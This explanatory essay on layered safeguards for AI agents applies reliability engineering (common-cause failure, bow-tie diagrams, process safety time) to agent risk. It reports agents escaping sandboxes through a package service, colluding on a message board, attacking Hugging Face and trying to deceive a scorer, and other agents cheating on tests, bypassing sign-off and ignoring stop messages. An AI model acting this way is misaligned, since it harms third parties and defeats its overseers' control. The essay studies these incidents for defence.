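The product rule also assumes that each layer gets its own chance to stop an action. A company that trains a model with human feedback and then AI feedback still has one model, which makes one decision about each tool call. The combination may well improve that decision, but multiplying the two methods' failure rates would treat it as two decisions. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls around the model, but consider them promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table.

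### One password, one administrator

Controls around the model can also fail together from a single cause. The shop's approval rule, its limited database account and the storage company's two-day hold run on three different systems, but one administrator may be able to change all three with one password. If that password is saved in a file on the agent's machine, an agent that finds it could approve its own command, give its account permission to delete, and cancel the hold.

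Analysts can include a cause like this separately in the calculation instead of folding it into β. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors can each fail independently, but both fail if solids plug their shared connection or someone miscalibrates both. The diagram of possible failures therefore has separate entries for the plug and the miscalibration.

Suppose the approval rule and the account limit each fail one time in ten, independently, and in two cases out of a hundred the agent finds and uses the administrator's password, which bypasses both. The chance that a deletion gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Adding another safeguard with the same failure rate that the password also bypasses lowers this only to about 0.021. Removing the password from the machine lowers it to 0.01 and takes almost no effort. Backups stored with the live data, as at PocketOS, have a similar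 weakness, because the same permission allows both to be deleted.

An administrator can be the common cause of several failures even if no password leaks. If she mistakes the production database for the test copy, that one error may lead her to relax the approval rule, widen the account's rights and shorten the hold. Separate passwords would not help, since she would enter each of them. A different person would have to control at least one of the safeguards, though a small organisation may have only one person who understands its systems. For hardware, Jones similarly recommends avoiding shared control, power and location, but he warns that some shared vulnerabilities will remain.

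### When another guard makes things worse

The extra layers discussed so far were at worst useless, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that an extra layer can do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might make the plants less secure.

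Adding safeguards can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is common-mode error. Every addition makes the system more complex and can connect parts that were meant to be separate, and each new guard might be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to do it. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

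All three have counterparts in the safeguards around an AI agent. Kim and colleagues warn that a filter may strip out the safety instructions that a later check relies on. Two employees who both review the agent's commands may each skim them, trusting the other to read closely. A manager who knows there are two reviewers may give the agent access she would otherwise refuse.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another, unlike independent machine parts. He added other reasons to expect worse performance, such as long shifts, rushed background checks and pressure on pay. But he objected that Sagan's conclusion depends on how strong these effects are, and that nobody had published data on this.

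He showed this by changing one line of Sagan's model of shirking. In that model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn's alternative instead multiplies it by 0.85 for each additional guard. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the combined effectiveness is as follows.

| Guards | 15 points subtracted for each addition | Multiplied by 0.85 for each addition |
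|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes the plant slightly less secure and a sixth leaves it defenceless. Under Bunn's, the benefit of adding guards fades and then reverses very slowly. Bunn finds the multiplied version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think the guards have become useless. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data either.

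Bunn also argued that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to win are more likely to fight, when they might otherwise run away. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. To settle the matter, he proposed comparing how guard forces of different sizes performed in the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already held.

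Bunn's argument about guards is more convincing, since Sagan's figures show only what could happen. But Sagan's warning carries some weight for people who approve an agent's commands. Extra guards make a force stronger in a fight, whereas a second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. The shop can make shirking harder by having its two reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers, and by requiring both to agree before the agent deletes anything.

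## Agents that try another route

If the shop's two reviewers refuse a deletion, the command doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal as more text, and it still has a task to finish. If an employee had asked it to reduce the shop's storage costs, for example, it may tell her that it can't, ask her what to do, or look for another way to free the space.

The product rule for layers does not account for an agent searching for another route. It assumes that safeguards do not affect how often the initiating event occurs, and that the danger ends once one of them works. These assumptions suit a petrol tank. If the high-level switch at Buncefield had closed the valves, the danger from that delivery would have ended. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, so a safeguard that works well on one route can lead to more attempts on the others.

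### Two routes to the same harm

Searching for another route can have a large effect. For example, two routes might lead to the same harm. The usual route has three safeguards, each of which independently misses one failure in ten, and the second route has none.

Suppose first that failures do not search. One in a hundred happens to take the open route, and the rest take the usual one. The chance that a failure ends in harm is

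0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 per cent, and most of this comes from the open route. A fourth safeguard on the usual route lowers the total only to 1.01 per cent.

Suppose a blocked agent keeps trying other things, and each attempt has a 0.2 chance of finding the open route. The chance that it misses the route ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it has about a 0.89 chance of finding it within ten attempts.

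| Defences | Harm per failure, without searching | Harm within ten attempts, with searching |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards on the usual route, none on the other | 1.1% | 89% |
| Four on the usual route, none on the other | 1.01% | 89% |
| Three on the usual route, one on the other | 0.2% | 18% |

In the last row, the new safeguard also misses one attempt in ten, so each attempt by the searching agent succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The last column ignores the small chance that a repeated attempt gets through on the usual route. Adding one safeguard to the neglected route reduces the risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard to the guarded route. The agent still has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding because it can try repeatedly.

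The 0.2 is illustrative. A real agent's chance would change from one attempt to the next. An agent that reads error messages may get better at searching or run out of ideas, and some agents do not search at all.

### Three ways for a run to end

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, by Mohamed Aly Bouke, gives a more general version of this calculation. It adapts a method from survival statistics for studying patients who could die from any of several competing causes.

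In the model, an agent makes up to K attempts, and each attempt can end the run in one of three ways. With probability s, the agent completes the task within its permissions. With probability g, it stops safely by declaring the task infeasible or asking a person, and takes no further action. With probability e, it escapes, which means that one of its actions takes effect outside the operator's limits. A monitor that can end the run adds a fourth outcome, with probability d. If none of these happens, the run continues, even if a safeguard blocked an out-of-scope attempt.

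These probabilities are called hazards, and each applies only while the run is still going. The escape hazard has two parts:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the boundary yield, the chance that such an attempt takes effect. If the hazards stay constant and h = s + g + e + d, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

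The term (1 − h)ᴷ is the chance that the run is still going after K attempts, so the square brackets contain the chance that it has ended. The fraction e / h is the share of endings that are escapes.

Bouke compares two agents that each get ten attempts, with no safe stopping and no monitor. If completion and escape each have a hazard of 0.01 per attempt, the agent escapes with probability 0.092. If each has a hazard of 0.10, the probability is 0.446. With unlimited attempts, both agents would escape half the time, so they differ only in how soon they escape or finish. An escape rate from a test with a fixed number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to what the same agent would do in a longer run. An operator who wanted to keep the slower agent's chance of escape below 5 per cent could allow it five attempts.

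The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. An agent cannot complete such a task within its permissions, so s is zero. If the agent never stops and no monitor ends the run, it will eventually escape, even if e is very small. Safe stopping reduces this risk. In the two-route example, an agent with a 0.2 chance per attempt of finding the open route and a 0.2 chance of stopping would escape about half the time, instead of 89 per cent.

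| Quantity | Meaning | Safeguards that mainly affect it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of an out-of-scope attempt | Training and written instructions |
| b | Chance that the attempt takes effect | Isolation, permissions, keeping credentials out of reach |
| K | Number of attempts | A cap on retries |
| g | Chance of a safe stop | Training and instructions that favour stopping |
| d | Chance that a monitor ends the run | A monitor that can terminate, not merely record |

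Halving the rate at which an agent attempts prohibited actions reduces the escape hazard as much as halving the chance that an attempt succeeds. Tests that record blocked attempts can measure the two separately. Bouke cites a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent. In another test, a model made such attempts in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Both models were very willing to attempt prohibited actions, but the second was stopped far more often.

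However, a and b each depend on both the agent and its environment. What the agent attempts depends on what the environment offers and on which attempts have already failed, and the yield depends on which attempt the agent chooses. If a sandbox blocks nearly every way out but has one weak service, b is low for an agent that tries things at random and much higher for one that concentrates on that service.

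Running many agents also raises the chance that at least one escapes. If N agents act independently, each with probability F of escaping, that chance is 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ. With 100 agents and a 1 per cent chance for each, it is about 63 per cent. Agents built on the same model and working on similar tasks are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lower the figure. If agents share what they find, each may also benefit from the others' attempts. Bouke treats this effect of sharing as a hypothesis that nobody has tested under controlled conditions.

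### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI describes its safeguards and their failure in a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' behaviour. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They did not assess the safeguards, so the account of how those failed relies on OpenAI's own report.

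| Safeguard | Where it sat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container for each run | Around the agent's programs | Some agents gained control of the virtual machine around it |
| Block on outbound traffic | At the edge of the sandbox | It refused direct connections, but agents went through the package service |
| Internal package service | Between the sandboxes and the public internet | It became the way out |
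| Security monitoring | On the research network | It raised an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI began shutting the tests down only on 19 July |
| Filters, standard instructions and Auto-Review | Around the model in OpenAI's products | OpenAI did not use them in these tests |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | On many of OpenAI's other workloads | It did not cover these tests |

The package service was itself a safety measure. Agents often need to install software, and OpenAI did not want their sandboxes to contact public software registries directly, so an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial product, fetched the packages for them. The service needed internet access and had to accept requests from the sandboxes. The block on outbound traffic covered only the direct connection from a sandbox to the internet, not the route through the package service. Agents found previously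 unknown flaws that let them use the service to send their own requests.

The service also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents began leaving messages in it, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. They could do this without any safeguard failing, because none covered that route.

OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and left out the instructions and reviewing model that accompany its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the missing reasoning monitors were a gap in coverage. In experiments that OpenAI designed after the incident, ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold,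 but they would not have closed the route through the package service.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs appeared in training. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the package service, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. That day, agents in a different workload used a second permitted service, intended for fetching web content under central control, to write files to Hugging Face.

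On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the paths known to be vulnerable. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The service still stood between the sandboxes and the internet, and agents could still leave messages in it. The people who handled the repair had not understood the importance of the messages that colleagues had seen in May.

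OpenAI later removed Artifactory from these environments. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through an intermediary, and enforces this both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI does not describe in detail what these two layers share, so it is unclear whether a single flaw could defeat both.

### Why the agents kept going

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Its training may also have taught it to look for unintended tools. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one of the model's training runs.

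METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. The agents that joined the message board had usually received an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not yield the flag. OpenAI describes them as trying to find solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

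By then the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They did not submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked a real company partly to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

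The incident does not settle whether operators should tell agents more or less about their safeguards. An accurate description of the scorer might have ended the search early, but only by letting the agents cheat successfully.

### What 22 incident reports reveal

Bouke looked for the same features in 22 incidents that developers and other primary sources reported between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, an action took effect outside the permitted scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. In 19 of the 22, agents had a way to send traffic out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. In 13, the agent reportedly continued instead of stopping or asking for help. Five reports contain no information about stopping.

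The 19 cases of open egress cover two faults. In the Irregular evaluations, somebody had left the network open. At OpenAI, direct connections were blocked, but traffic got out through a permitted service. An operator can find the first fault by trying to connect from inside the sandbox, but that test would have missed the second because the direct connection would have failed.

Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its permissions. The ExploitGym figures are the strongest evidence that this matters. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up 7 per cent, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

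The ratio compares tasks, not attempts. Agents may have spent much longer on the unsolved tasks, so part of the ratio may reflect a larger K rather than a greater readiness to break rules at each attempt. OpenAI's data on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model may think, offers some support for this. As Bouke reads OpenAI's chart, participation in the message board was near zero at the three lowest settings and about 7 per cent at the highest. The ratio also holds only if both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

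The audit has more general weaknesses. It is a preprint by a single author, who also devised the model that determined what to look for. A second reader independently judged whether the task in each incident had been feasible, and the two agreed in only 55 per cent of cases, mostly because one of them thought the report lacked this information. Bouke lists feasibility as unknown for nine incidents.

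Developers tend to write reports when something has got through, so the count of 20 out of 22 also does not mean that boundaries usually fail. Developers seldom mention how many attempts their safeguards blocked beforehand, so nobody can calculate b from these reports. The report on an agent that got out at its first attempt could look very similar to the report on one that got out after 500 failures. The first case would call for a new boundary, while in the second the boundary was strong and a limit on attempts would probably have been enough.

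### A way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. It uses programming tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict the written specification. A model that follows the specification will fail the tests, so any model that passes must have cheated. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

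In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 could flag a task for a person to look at. Bouke reports that this cut its cheating from 54 to 9 per cent on one group of tasks. Hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero, as expected, since it removed a way to cheat. The effect of the flag is more interesting because the model could still cheat. It may have chosen to stop when it would otherwise have cheated, or the offer of help may have changed its approach from the start. Either would be good for an operator, but the published figures don't show which happened because the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome.

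Agents do not reliably recognise when to stop. FeasiGen, a test by Cheng and colleagues, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing a tool that each one required. Depending on the model, agents carried on regardless in 23.5 to 73.9 per cent of these tasks, across nine models. In HopRefusalBench, by Xie and colleagues, models that had correctly declined to answer a question reversed between 20 and 67 per cent of those refusals when they went on searching. A harness that responds to a stop by telling the agent to try again may therefore undo a correct decision.

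The harness also has to make stopping possible. When the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, the command failed because of a configuration error. The agent then tried to give up seven more times. In Bouke's model, it had a strong disposition to stop, but g was zero because nothing it did could end the run.

The agents at OpenAI had a related problem, which the company describes as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". METR searched its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another thought that reporting was not its task. None of them looked for a way to report, so most of them might not have used a button for calling a person. OpenAI is now training models by rewarding them for identifying broken tasks and for stopping or asking for clarification.

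Those rewards go against common practice in testing. Of the 102 agent safety evaluations in Bouke's audit, 26 counted safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 58 did not record it. In 79, running out of attempts counted as failure. A developer comparing models on such tests could not tell an agent that asked for help from one that tried everything and failed.

An agent that stops at every error is of little use, so the shop can treat errors and refusals differently. If the database server times out, the agent should try again. If a permission check refuses a command twice, the harness could end the run and send the employee a note explaining what the agent was trying to do and why. She could then grant the permission or change the task. A cap on refusals limits the agent's search for other routes without limiting its ordinary work, but it misses any attempt that no check refuses.

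### Persistence, misunderstanding and evasion

An agent deliberately evades a safeguard when it recognises a limit and chooses an action because it gets past that limit. Saying that an agent "routed around" a safeguard suggests this kind of intent, but the same actions can have more innocent explanations. A persistent agent may treat a refusal as another technical fault and try the next method. The model controlling Gemini CLI may have been doing only this when it wrote a file through the shell after the file tool had blocked the write. An agent may also misunderstand its situation, for example by believing that a real company is part of a simulation.

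The attack on Hugging Face provides good evidence of deliberate evasion. METR checked a sample of transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and that none concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also frequently reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. A few recognised the same facts and refused to take part, which suggests that the others were also able to see the problem.

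The other two explanations apply to parts of the same incident. The search began as persistence, when agents could not solve their tasks and tried whatever tools they had. Misunderstanding also played a part. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board, the first went ahead as if somebody with authority had approved it. The evasion was also limited. METR found that the agents worked hard to deceive the scoring program but rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and only weakly when they did.

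These accounts rely on what the models wrote as they worked, which is incomplete evidence of what caused their actions. Anthropic had to revise its account of the Irregular incidents after accepting such statements too readily. METR had only a few days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The distinction matters most for safeguards that act on the agent's choices. A persistent agent needs a way to stop and a limit on retries, whereas one that has misunderstood needs a clear statement of what it may do. Neither measure reliably stops an agent that knows the rule and has decided to break it. A database account without permission to delete prevents all three kinds of agent from deleting records, provided they have no other way to reach them. Bouke therefore counts every out-of-scope attempt,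 whatever the agent intended.

Operators can make the three cases easier to tell apart by changing how they word refusals. A blocked connection often produces the same error message as a broken one, which gives an agent no reason to treat it as a prohibition. Operators can instead write a message telling the agent that they have forbidden the action and that it should stop and ask, which gives a persistent agent a reason to stop. If an agent reads this message and still tries another route, confusion is a much less likely explanation. The message should not explain how the check works, because an agent looking for a way past it could use the explanation.

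## Detection, interruption and recovery

A check can block only the actions it catches beforehand. If the shop's agent deletes customer records with a command that passed every check, the shop can still try to interrupt the deletion, restore the records and prevent a recurrence. These safeguards act after something has gone wrong, so their value depends on how fast the harm develops and how much of it is reversible.

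### The bow-tie diagram

Process engineers use a diagram called a bow-tie to show the safeguards before and after an accident. The knot in the middle is the top event, the moment when people lose control of something dangerous, for example when petrol spills from a tank. The causes are on the left of the knot and the possible consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers sit between the causes and the top event, and recovery barriers sit between the top event and its consequences.

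*Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) traces the bow tie diagram to the chemical company ICI and to Australian training courses in the 1980s. The diagram became popular after the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster criticised the industry's understanding of its risks.

Manton and colleagues do not allow a missing or broken barrier to appear as a cause. Failed brakes cannot make a driver lose control of a car parked in a garage, so the cause in a driving diagram is high speed. In the shop's diagram, the agent mistaking the live database for a test copy is a cause, but the absence of an approval rule is not. A prevention barrier must be able to stop its threat completely, whereas a recovery barrier, on the right-hand side of the diagram, need only reduce the damage. In their example, a water curtain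 against escaping ammonia might cover half of the wind directions and reduce the impact by 70 per cent.

Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or recovery depends on the choice of top event. If the shop chooses the loss of live records, a limited database account is prevention and a backup is recovery. If it chooses the agent issuing a deletion command, the limited account moves to the right-hand side, with recovery, because it takes effect after the command.

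The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, a page of safety guidance, calls for equivalent safeguards before and after a failure. This is reasonable for deleted records, which the shop can restore. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop can do very little afterwards, so nearly all the safeguards have to come before the leak.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also arranges safeguards around a sequence in which risk factors lead to failures and failures lead to consequences. Prevention controls act before the failure, while recovery controls detect it and limit its consequences. For example, one agent may pass a wrong figure to a second agent, which relies on it. A fixed handover format with required fields helps prevent this. A check for implausible values and a way to return to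 the last good state help with recovery.

The framework also includes two kinds of measure that don't fit on either side. Foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, supply what the other controls need, and assurance activities test whether those controls work. Reid and colleagues put most logging in the foundational group, but they list a log of how each agent interpreted its input as a recovery control. This stretches their own definition, because the log helps people trace an error but doesn't limit its consequences until somebody acts on it.

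### Monitors that record, alert or stop

Manton and colleagues divide the work of an active barrier into detecting a problem, deciding what to do and acting. A monitor that only records leaves all three to whoever reads the log. One that sends an alert detects the problem but leaves the decision and the action to a person, while one that stops the run does all three.

Only the third kind interrupts the failure directly, because the agent runs its next command without waiting for someone to read a log or an alert. Logs and alerts help people respond later, such as by restoring a file, withdrawing a password or rewriting a rule.

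An alert must reach someone who understands it and can stop the agent. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion but let the run continue. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and roll back actions that are not yet final.

A person with the authority to stop an agent also needs a stop control that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent start deleting her email. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, she had lost more than 200 emails. Her messages were more text for the model to interpret, whereas ending the process did not depend on the model. In the incidents Wang and colleagues studied, people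 who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent.

Reid and colleagues report a milder case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents that share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

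A stop control has to cover everything the agent has started. Sub-agents may keep running after the agent that launched them has ended, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to them and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Withdrawing the agents' credentials would also block any process that the shutdown missed.

### Process safety time

How soon a stop must arrive depends on the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* bases its definition on the IEC 61508 standard and describes this as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes another part of the standard, in which the period ends when the protective action has to be complete. The second definition gives a more useful deadline, because a valve that starts to close just before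 the tank overflows will close too late to prevent the overflow.

If T is the process safety time, a safeguard can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < T

Engineers often apply a stricter rule of thumb, that the response should take less than half of T. In a note published by InstMC, a professional body for measurement and control, the author asks what could justify that margin. He or she also starts timing when the safeguard should first react, because nobody may know when the original fault began. A member of the committee for a related standard said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often use the term wrongly. The committee was therefore defining a separate one, maximum equipment response time.

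The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The delays in the following table are assumptions, chosen to be fairly kind to the person.

| Stage | Automatic stop | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the deletion | 1 second | 5 seconds for an alert to arrive |
| Decide what to do | 1 second | 60 seconds |
| Act | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Total | 3 seconds | 75 seconds |

The automatic stop would be in time even if the nine-second limit were halved. The reviewer misses the limit by 66 seconds. Training reviewers to decide faster would not solve this, because the alert and the action alone take 15 seconds.

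Even the automatic stop may be too slow. The agent sent a single request, and if the server would have finished the job after accepting it, stopping the agent after three seconds would have achieved nothing. The stop would have had to come before the request was sent. An operator therefore has to find out when an action becomes irrevocable, which may be well before its effects are complete.

The other solution is to make T longer. A 48-hour hold on deletions gives the reviewer more than 2,000 times the 75 seconds she needs. This only helps if she knows that a deletion is waiting. If the agent requests one at six on Friday evening and nobody works at weekends, the hold expires on Sunday evening, before anyone reads the alert.

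### Designing actions so that people can undo them

Wang and colleagues argue that designers cannot add an undo function afterwards, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. They cite an agent that was supposed to clear one project's cache but instead deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. If the agent had only been able to delete files by moving them to the recycle bin, the user could have restored them easily.

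Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour hold, applies this idea to a whole service. It protects against a mistake only if the agent cannot also shorten the hold or permanently delete the held data.

Snapshots are copies of the data at particular moments. If the shop takes one every hour, it can lose up to an hour of orders. It also has to keep them long enough. If an agent gradually corrupts delivery addresses for a month before anyone notices, and the shop keeps snapshots for only a week, every copy contains the damage. A different account should control the snapshots, so that the agent can't reach any credential that could delete or overwrite them.

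A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Until a program commits the changes, the server can discard them and leave the data as it was. The shop could let its agent prepare changes but commit them only after they pass a separate check. If the agent meant to correct one address but its command altered 4,000, the changes would fail the check and the server would discard them all. Transactions also help when a monitor stops an agent halfway through a job, because the server discards the uncommitted changes. They are less suitable for long tasks because they can make other database users wait.

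None of these methods can recall an email once it has been sent. Reid and colleagues list "cross-boundary irreversibility" as a risk factor, meaning that once data or a commitment has passed to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy has to go through people or the courts. The same problem can arise between individuals. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed somebody from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system would let it do. When the user asked it to undo the removal, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

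Operators can delay such effects, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or payments until the end of the day. They can also have the agent complete the reversible steps first. If the shop's agent updates an order and then emails the customer, someone has a chance to correct a wrong update before the customer hears about it.

### What users could know, see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues based their classification on two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for agent products, for incidents tagged as agentic, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure had not arisen between the agent and people. They identified 12 kinds of failure in the remaining 695 incidents.

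They also recorded how independently each agent was working. At low autonomy, the user took part in each contribution the agent made. At high autonomy, the agent made and carried out decisions itself, while the user delegated, approved or watched. Agents were working at high autonomy in 242 incidents, or 35 per cent. Eight of the 12 kinds of failure concern what people could know, see, stop or undo. One incident may count towards several kinds.

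| What people could not do | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Know where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| See what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| Notice an error before it affected later steps or people | 152 | 38 |
| Easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Act in time on a failure they could see | 60 | 54 |
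| Regain control when they tried to intervene | 42 | 17 |
| Undo the harm or get it put right | 42 | 20 |

The sixth row stands out because 54 of the 60 incidents in which people had no time to act involved high autonomy. We would expect this from the process safety time, because an agent that completes many steps between human decisions leaves little time to catch any one of them. But the result partly follows from the definitions, since a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object.

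The researchers warn that their counts reflect what people reported, not how often each failure happens. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so differences between the groups may reflect newer products or journalists' interests. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all qualifying incidents. None of the 23 required a new category.

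The study's definition of an agent is also broad. It includes chatbots that posed as therapists and a smart speaker that played loud music at two in the morning, so many of the low-autonomy cases have little bearing on software that edits databases. The more useful finding is that failures often depended on how someone had set up the agent. Even with the same model and task, the setup could determine whether a user had time to object.

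### Letting the agent repair the damage

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests whether agents can detect and repair their own incidents. Each rule consists of a tool that triggers it, a description in ordinary language of what counts as an incident, and instructions for repair. After every use of that tool, the agent's model inspects the environment and judges whether the description fits. If it does, the agent carries out the repair with its own tools and abandons the original task.

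In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under the rule, the agent deletes the copy and checks the folder for others. This works if nobody has already read the copy.

The researchers ran AIR with GPT-5 on agents that wrote code, carried out household tasks in a simulated environment, or used a web browser. The tasks came from published collections of risky instructions, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the descriptions of each risk. They counted only tasks in which the agent actually caused an incident. Adding up their categories gives these totals:

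| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | All 122 for which they attempted repair | 17 seconds |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 31 seconds |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 38 seconds |

The repair figures exclude 445 coding incidents classed as irreversible. Some were irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. Others were faults in newly written code, which an agent could presumably have corrected, so 445 is not a count of permanent harm. Still, the perfect repair score covers only about a fifth of the coding incidents.

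When the researchers removed the written repair instructions and let the agent work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent for household tasks and from 98 to 77 per cent for browser tasks. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks. The checks made runs on the harmless tasks about 40 per cent longer.

AIR's weakness is that the same model causes, detects and repairs incidents, so one misunderstanding can cause an incident and also prevent the model from detecting or repairing it. The high detection rates show that a model can often recognise an incident when it is prompted with a rule to check for one. But the rules described risks that the researchers already knew were in the tasks.

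AIR would also have been too late for a nine-second deletion, because its check begins only after the step has finished, but 17 seconds would be more than enough if the data were under a 48-hour hold.

### Approval by habit

If an agent must ask a person before it acts, even a slow reviewer can prevent the harm. The command does not run until she decides, so the process safety time does not start before then. This puts approval on the left side of the bow-tie, with the other preventive barriers.

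Wang and colleagues note that approval can also fail when an agent skips the step, when the step is missing for the one operation that matters, or when the agent inherits the approver's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. That access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, even though the engineer was no longer making the decision. Kiro took an AWS cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

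Reviewers can also start approving requests without properly checking them, partly because frequent requests tire them. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers trust the system because it is usually right, and that in time they may lose the skills they need to judge its work. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless ones before seeing a harmful one.

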